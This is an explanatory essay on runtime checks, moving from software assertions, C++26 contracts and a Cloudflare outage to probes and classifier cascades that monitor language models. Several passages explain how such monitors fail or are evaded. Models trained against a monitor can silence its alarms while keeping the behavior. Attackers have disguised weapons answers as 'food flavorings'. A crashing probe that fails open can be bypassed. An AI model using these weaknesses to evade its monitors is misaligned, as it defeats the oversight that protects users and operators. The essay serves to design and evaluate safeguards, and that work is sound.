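Gorbett and colleagues use logic as the outside knowledge for language models. They ask a model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so they can detect the error without knowing which sentence is false. If two models each accept both sentences, they must share an error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they detected 30 to 78% of the errors shared by two models' answers, depending on the dataset, and 5 to 77% of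 those shared by two probes. The method can't detect the rest, in which both accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because those judgments are consistent.

Giving a program more relations to check helps only if they involve what breaks. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) found that self-improving agents' own checks missed 48 to 65% of failures. For one group of changes in the video game Seaquest, adding informative relations reduced the miss rate from 59% to 5%, while adding the same number of unrelated relations reduced it only to 58%.

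### Training on what a check flags

Kang and colleagues also used their assertions to improve the networks. They first used them to choose which examples people should label. For the street video, this reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing examples at random or by the network's uncertainty. They also used the assertions to generate labels automatically. If a car vanished for one frame, the program filled in its position from the neighboring frames and trained the network on the result. The first two rows below use mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the network finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there.

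| Application | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Street video | 34.4 | 49.9 |
| Self-driving cars | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Heart recordings (accuracy) | 70.7% | 72.1% |

These are real gains, because the accuracy scores did not depend on the assertions. But choosing examples this way relies on fewer alarms meaning higher accuracy, which becomes less safe to assume the more training depends on the alarms. When an ordinary assertion fails, a programmer looks for the cause and changes the code. Training instead adjusts the weights in whatever way improves the training score. If that score includes the alarm, the alarm may stop without the answer improving. Experiments with language models have shown that training against a monitor can reduce its alarms without removing the behavior it was meant to detect.

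A check can also lose its independence by accident. Kang and colleagues trained the self-driving cars' camera network on vehicle positions taken from LIDAR. If the LIDAR network regularly mistakes a bush for a car, the camera network may learn to make the same mistake. The two will then agree on the wrong answer, a common-mode failure caused by the training.

Developers can avoid much of this by keeping a check's results out of training. They can still use its alarms to stop an output or call in a person. They would also need to avoid choosing between versions of a model by which raises the fewest alarms, since that favors versions that satisfy the check, as training would, but more slowly. Developers who do this give up an inexpensive source of training data. As a compromise, they can train with some checks and reserve others for measurement.

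Using a check to select examples for people to label is safer than using it to generate the labels, but it still changes what the check's results mean. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors and a check catches 600. Retraining on labeled examples of the flagged errors removes 500 of those 600 and only 50 of the other 400. Alarms on real errors fall by 83%, but total errors fall by only 55%, and the check now catches 100 of the 450 that remain. Its detection rate has dropped from 60% to 22%, although the check is the same. The developer needs a new set of labeled examples, selected without the check, to detect this drop.

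## Which checks should stay on in deployment, and what should follow a failure?

After measuring a check's error rates, a developer still has to decide whether to run it on live traffic and what the program should do when the check fails. In much ordinary software, one build setting decides both. The C++ standards committee recently tried to set out the options more carefully, and the result has been unusually controversial.

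### Four settings for one assertion

C++26, the forthcoming version of the language, includes a feature called contracts, which lets programmers write preconditions, postconditions and assertions as part of the language. Each of these can run under any of four settings, known as semantics:

| Setting | Tests the condition? | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | Nothing |
| Observe | Yes | The program calls a handler and carries on |
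| Enforce | Yes | The program calls the handler and then stops |
| Quick-enforce | Yes | The program stops at once |

The handler is a function that typically records which condition failed and where.

Whoever compiles the program normally chooses the setting, usually with a compiler option. *Contracts 2026* (wrocpp, 2026) lists the options in GCC 16.1, an April release of a widely used compiler. The designers allowed this choice because they regard assertions as redundant. Every condition in a correct program is true, so skipping the test should change nothing.

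The dispute is about incorrect programs. *Contracts make C++ less safe* (Spicer, Voutilainen and Garcia Sanchez, 2025) gives an example. A library's developers compile it with quick-enforce, and it contains a function that requires a positive number. A customer uses the same function in a program compiled with ignore. Both compilations may produce a copy of the function, but the finished program keeps only one. If it keeps the customer's copy, the library can call the function with zero and no check will stop it, even though the library's developers chose the strictest setting.

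Neațu, Alexandrescu and colleagues (2026), in *RO 2-056 6.11.2 [basic.contract.eval] Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable*, added that programmers who can't rely on an assertion have to repeat the test in ordinary code, and that the two copies can become inconsistent. On the other side, Berne and Doumler (2025), in *Contextualizing Contracts Concerns*, had answered earlier objections by arguing that the committee had already discussed them and reached consensus.

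The committee adopted contracts in February 2025 by 100 votes to 14. But according to Sutter's *C++26 is done (again)!* (2026), the first international ballot on C++26 failed, mostly because of contracts. The C++ Alliance had urged national standards bodies to vote no. In November 2026 the committee added a label that makes an assertion always enforced, whatever settings the rest of the program uses. It then voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to send C++26 out again with contracts still in it. The label solves the library's problem for any assertion that carries it, but build settings still determine whether other assertions are enforced.

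An operator of a language model can run into the same confusion. One product might block an answer when a probe raises an alarm, another might only log the alarm, and a third might have the probe switched off. A week without alarms would then mean something different in each, so each log entry should include the setting that applied.

### The life jacket at sea

Developers have long switched assertions off in released software because checks take time, and because a program that stops in front of a customer may do more harm than one that continues with a slightly wrong value. In *Hints on Programming Language Design* (1973), Tony Hoare criticized developers for running elaborate checks while nobody relies on the results, then removing them when a wrong result could be disastrous. He compared this to wearing a life jacket for sailing practice on land and taking it off at sea.

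Switching assertions off can also break a program. If an assertion's condition deletes an item from a list and tests whether the deletion worked, the item stays in the list when assertions are off.

Hoare's argument is most convincing when checks have little overhead, as many do. Rosenblum's 116 assertions didn't noticeably slow Yeast. In 2024, Google reported that bounds checks in its C++ library, which test that a program stays inside a block of data, slowed its services by an average of 0.3%. Checks that follow a sequence of events can slow a program more, since the monitor has to update its records at every relevant event. Chen and Roșu (2007) tested JavaMOP, a tool that generates such monitors for Java programs, and found a slowdown of more than 10% in fewer than 8% of their experiments.

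Many large software projects keep two kinds of assertion, one for debugging and one that always runs. Neațu and colleagues list examples of the second kind, including those in Google's Abseil library, the WebKit browser engine and Mozilla's Gecko. This seems a good model for networks too, because some internal checks take much more compute than others. Testing for invalid numbers takes little, so there is hardly any reason to turn it off. Checksums on matrix multiplication are harder to justify, since the exact version for integers cut throughput by 30%.

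A developer who can't afford a check on every run can apply it to some of them. In *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (2003), Liblit, Aiken and colleagues proposed sharing the cost of assertions among a program's users, so that each copy tests only a random few. The same idea works for checksums on some faults. Suppose a server checks one multiplication in ten, chosen at random. A single flipped bit escapes nine times out of ten. But a failing chip that goes on producing errors large enough to detect will probably be found, since the chance of catching at least one of n errors is

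1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which reaches 99% after 44 errors. Sampling therefore suits faults that recur. It is much less suitable for an event that does its damage the first time, such as a single answer with instructions for making a weapon.

### What a probe costs

Probes are cheap enough to run on everything. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with a model that has 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A linear probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or

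2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, while a probe on a single layer needs only about 8,000, a millionth as many. McKenzie and colleagues report a reduction in computation of this size for probes that detected high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did.

The saving depends on reusing activations that the monitored model computes anyway. An operator who probed a different model would have to run that model too, which would use up most of the saving. Operation counts also leave out the time needed to move activations through memory, which made checksums slower than their arithmetic suggests. Even so, the compute a probe uses is rarely a good reason to leave it off, because responding to its alarms usually takes far more resources.

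### A cheap check in front of an expensive one

The probe in the earlier base-rate example raised about 1,090 alarms per million exchanges, of which only 90, or 8%, were real. A cascade sends the flagged exchanges to a second reviewer that needs more compute, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation. Suppose this reviewer recognizes 95% of the bad exchanges it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It then confirms about 86 of the 90 real alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false ones, which raises the share of real alarms from 8% to about 90%. The reviewer reads only about 1,090 of the million exchanges.

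This assumes that the two stages make independent errors. A harmless exchange that the probe wrongly flags, such as a chemistry student's question about explosives, may be one that almost any reviewer would also flag. The first two rows of the table show what happens if the reviewer wrongly flags 20% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%. The last row shows a probe with a lower threshold.

| Probe | Exchanges reviewed per million | Reviewer's false-alarm rate on these | Bad exchanges caught, out of 100 | Final alarms that are real |
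|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 1,090 | 1% | 86 | 90% |
| Catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 1,090 | 20% | 86 | 30% |
| Catches 99%, 5% false alarms | 50,100 | 1% | 94 | 16% |

The lower threshold can help the cascade catch more harmful exchanges, because the reviewer sees only what the probe flags. But it also sends the reviewer 50 times as many harmless exchanges, which the reviewer might wrongly flag. The operator therefore needs a very accurate reviewer to benefit from a sensitive probe without many false alarms.

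Anthropic's current design works this way. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the scores, like the observe setting in C++. The system would have refused 0.05% of all queries, which means it would have allowed more than 99% of those the probe escalated.

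Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of Anthropic's safeguards. In the last column, a serious weakness means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
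| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Reading the answer together with the prompt helps because attackers had persuaded models to disguise their answers, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The small language model in the third system greatly reduced the compute needed, but it still had to read every exchange. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger model, which read about 10% of the traffic, so the small model accounted for 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that. The original version of the first system added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, and 3.5% of 23% is 0.8%, which fits the figure of about 1% in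 Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The compute savings are impressive, but the improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper's main text emphasizes a drop in the refusal rate from 0.38%, the figure reported for the original system, to 0.05%. But in the paper's own comparison, the older design had a rate of 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The refusal rate also doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes. A rate of 0.05% is 5 refusals per 10,000 queries, so if only 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most one of those five refusals could be correct.

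The evidence that the final system is the hardest to attack is also weak. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testing took more than 1,700 hours, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

The two stages aren't fully separate either. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is

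0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score,

where both scores are the totals before conversion to probabilities. A probe that is confidently wrong can therefore outvote the classifier that is supposed to check it. Averaging did improve detection in Anthropic's tests, so this may be a sensible trade, but the independent-error calculation doesn't apply to such a system.

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for its Gemini probes, which passed the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that Google's probes read one layer and only the user's input, while Anthropic's read all layers and both the input and the answer. It also notes that both systems address misuse by people, so their results don't show whether a probe would still work if training had taught the model to evade it.

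A cascade cannot reveal what its first stage misses, so an operator also has to review some of the traffic that raised no alarm. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it samples 5% of unflagged traffic. In the example above, a 5% sample would add about 50,000 exchanges to review per million, 46 times the number of alarms. On average, it would contain 0.5 of the 10 missed bad exchanges. Sampling high-scoring exchanges more heavily is more efficient. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. Reviewing half of those and 0.5% of the rest takes about 10,000 reviews and finds four misses on average. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator counts each miss from the first group twice and each miss from the second group 200 times.

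### A failed check that stopped Cloudflare

A check can work exactly as written and still cause a disaster if nobody has planned for what happens when it fails. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its servers use a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, the servers receive a new file listing the features (individual traits of a request) the model should use. The servers set aside memory for these features in advance, so the code allowed at most 200, and the model was using about 60.

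Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on November 18, 2025, that began when engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that built the feature file started returning extra rows, because whoever wrote it had assumed the query would have access to only one set of tables. The new file had more than 200 features. In the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles customers' requests, the check correctly returned an error. But the surrounding code did not handle the error, so the program crashed, and visitors to many websites got an error page.

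Instead of crashing, the older version of the proxy gave every request a bot score of zero. That score was indistinguishable from a real one, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. This failure was less visible than a crash and, for those customers, possibly no better.

The fault was also hard to recognize. For a while, only part of the database produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. The company's debugging tools added information to every uncaught error, which used so much processing power that it slowed the network further. After about three hours, the engineers restored an earlier file and most traffic recovered.

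The limit was reasonable and worth keeping. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a follow-up from 2026, describes better responses to a failure. If a new file is invalid, the servers keep using the last good one, which the company calls failing stale. If they have no good file, each service follows a choice made in advance, either to fail open (let traffic through without the check) or to fail closed (refuse it). For bot scores, Cloudflare chose to fail open. New files also reach a small part of the network first, which should limit the damage from a bad one.

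Whether a language model should fail open, and keep answering when a check breaks, depends on what the check protects against. Failing open makes sense for a probe that only helps to measure traffic. If a probe that blocks weapons instructions failed open, attackers could get around it with any prompt that crashed it, perhaps a very long one. The program should also treat a missing score or a score of "not a number" as a failure of the check, since a careless comparison will pass the latter.

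### Simpler replacements

Cloudflare's old file is an example of keeping something simpler or better tested ready in case the main component fails. Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975) made this idea precise with the recovery block. The program saves its state, runs the main version of some code, and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the test fails, the program restores the saved state and tries a different version. If every version fails, the block reports an error to the code that called it.

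For a routine that sorts a list, the acceptance test might check that the result is in order and has the same sum as the original. The test is much simpler than sorting, but it isn't complete. It would accept [2, 2, 2, 4] as a sorted version of [4, 1, 3, 2], since both add up to 10.

A recovery block tests a result after the code has produced it, which is too late for a machine that moves. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) explains the Simplex architecture, which intervenes earlier. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe.

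Suppose a learned program drives a car at 20 meters per second and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 meters between checks, so the monitor must take over when an obstacle is 42 meters away, assuming the learned program doesn't speed up in the meantime. The learned program may have done nothing wrong by then. The monitor's condition describes what the fallback can handle, so nobody has to specify what good driving looks like.

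### What can a language model fall back on?

For a chatbot, the simplest fallback is a fixed refusal. It needs no verification and does little damage if the alarm was false. GAVEL's phishing rule, for instance, specifies a refusal. A refusal can still come too late, because the program can't take back text the user has already read. Cunningham and colleagues therefore score the answer while the model is generating it and block the rest after a single flag. Their probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd token is less likely to cut off a harmless answer.

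Another option is to let the model try again, as in a recovery block. This works well if the first answer was bad luck, but badly if the model produces a harmful answer every time. If the probe misses 10% of these answers and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The program should therefore allow very few attempts before handling the failure in a different way.

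A weaker model that the developer has more reason to trust could serve as the simple controller. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested a version of this in which a trusted model edited suspicious code from a stronger one. The comparison with Simplex is loose because nobody has verified the weaker model the way engineers can verify a braking rule.

Stopping is harder for agents, which act on the world through tools. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's files may leave some in the old place, some in the new one and a few in neither. Simplex suggests putting the check before any action that the program can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. Even a correct alarm may be of little use after such an action, but before it the program can still restore a saved state, pause the agent and ask a person.

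How strong a response an alarm justifies depends on how often such alarms are real. Let q be that share, L the harm that stopping would prevent when the alarm is real, and S the cost of stopping. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile on average if

qL > S, or L/S > 1/q.

With the probe alone, q is 8%, so the harm has to be at least 12 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. After the second stage in the example, q is 90%, and the harm has to be only slightly worse than an unnecessary refusal. S is very small when the response is to send the exchange to a reviewer, so a probe whose alarms are mostly false can still be a good first stage. The formula leaves out effects that build up over time, such as users leaving after repeated refusals or attackers learning from them.

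### Steering as a side effect

The program can also respond to an alarm by steering, which means changing the activations and letting the model continue. The user still gets an answer, but steering breaks the rule behind C++'s four settings, that a check shouldn't affect a correct program. Rosenblum's tool rejected assignments inside assertions for the same reason. In C++26, a compiler may run an assertion's condition more than once or sometimes skip it. If the condition adds one to a counter, the counter may end up at 0, 1 or 17, so a program that depends on its value is faulty.

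Steering in response to a false alarm changes a computation that was going well. Steering also interferes with other checks, because a second probe at a later layer reads the altered activations. The second probe's result then depends on whether the earlier probe is on, so the operator can't measure the two probes' error rates separately.

The clearest problem is that steering can silence the alarm without correcting the behavior. The earlier example of a probe had activations h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1.2, 0.4, −2) and a total of 0.5, which gave a score of 0.62 and an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. The squared length of w is 1.2² + 0.4² + 2² = 5.6, so subtracting w/5.6 from the activations lowers the total by exactly 1:

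h′ = h − w/5.6 = (1.79, −1.07, 0.86).

The total is now −0.5 and the score is 0.38, so the alarm has stopped. It would have stopped no matter what the probe was detecting, because the change was calculated to lower that score. If the probe had learned to recognize banks instead of scams, steering against it might give the user a scam that doesn't mention a bank.

ClearView's patches to Firefox also changed a running program, but separate monitors showed whether each patch worked. Steering needs a separate check as well. An operator can measure how often steering damages harmless answers by generating them with and without it. In deployment, a classifier can check the finished text of the steered answer, and the program can refuse to answer if that check fails too.
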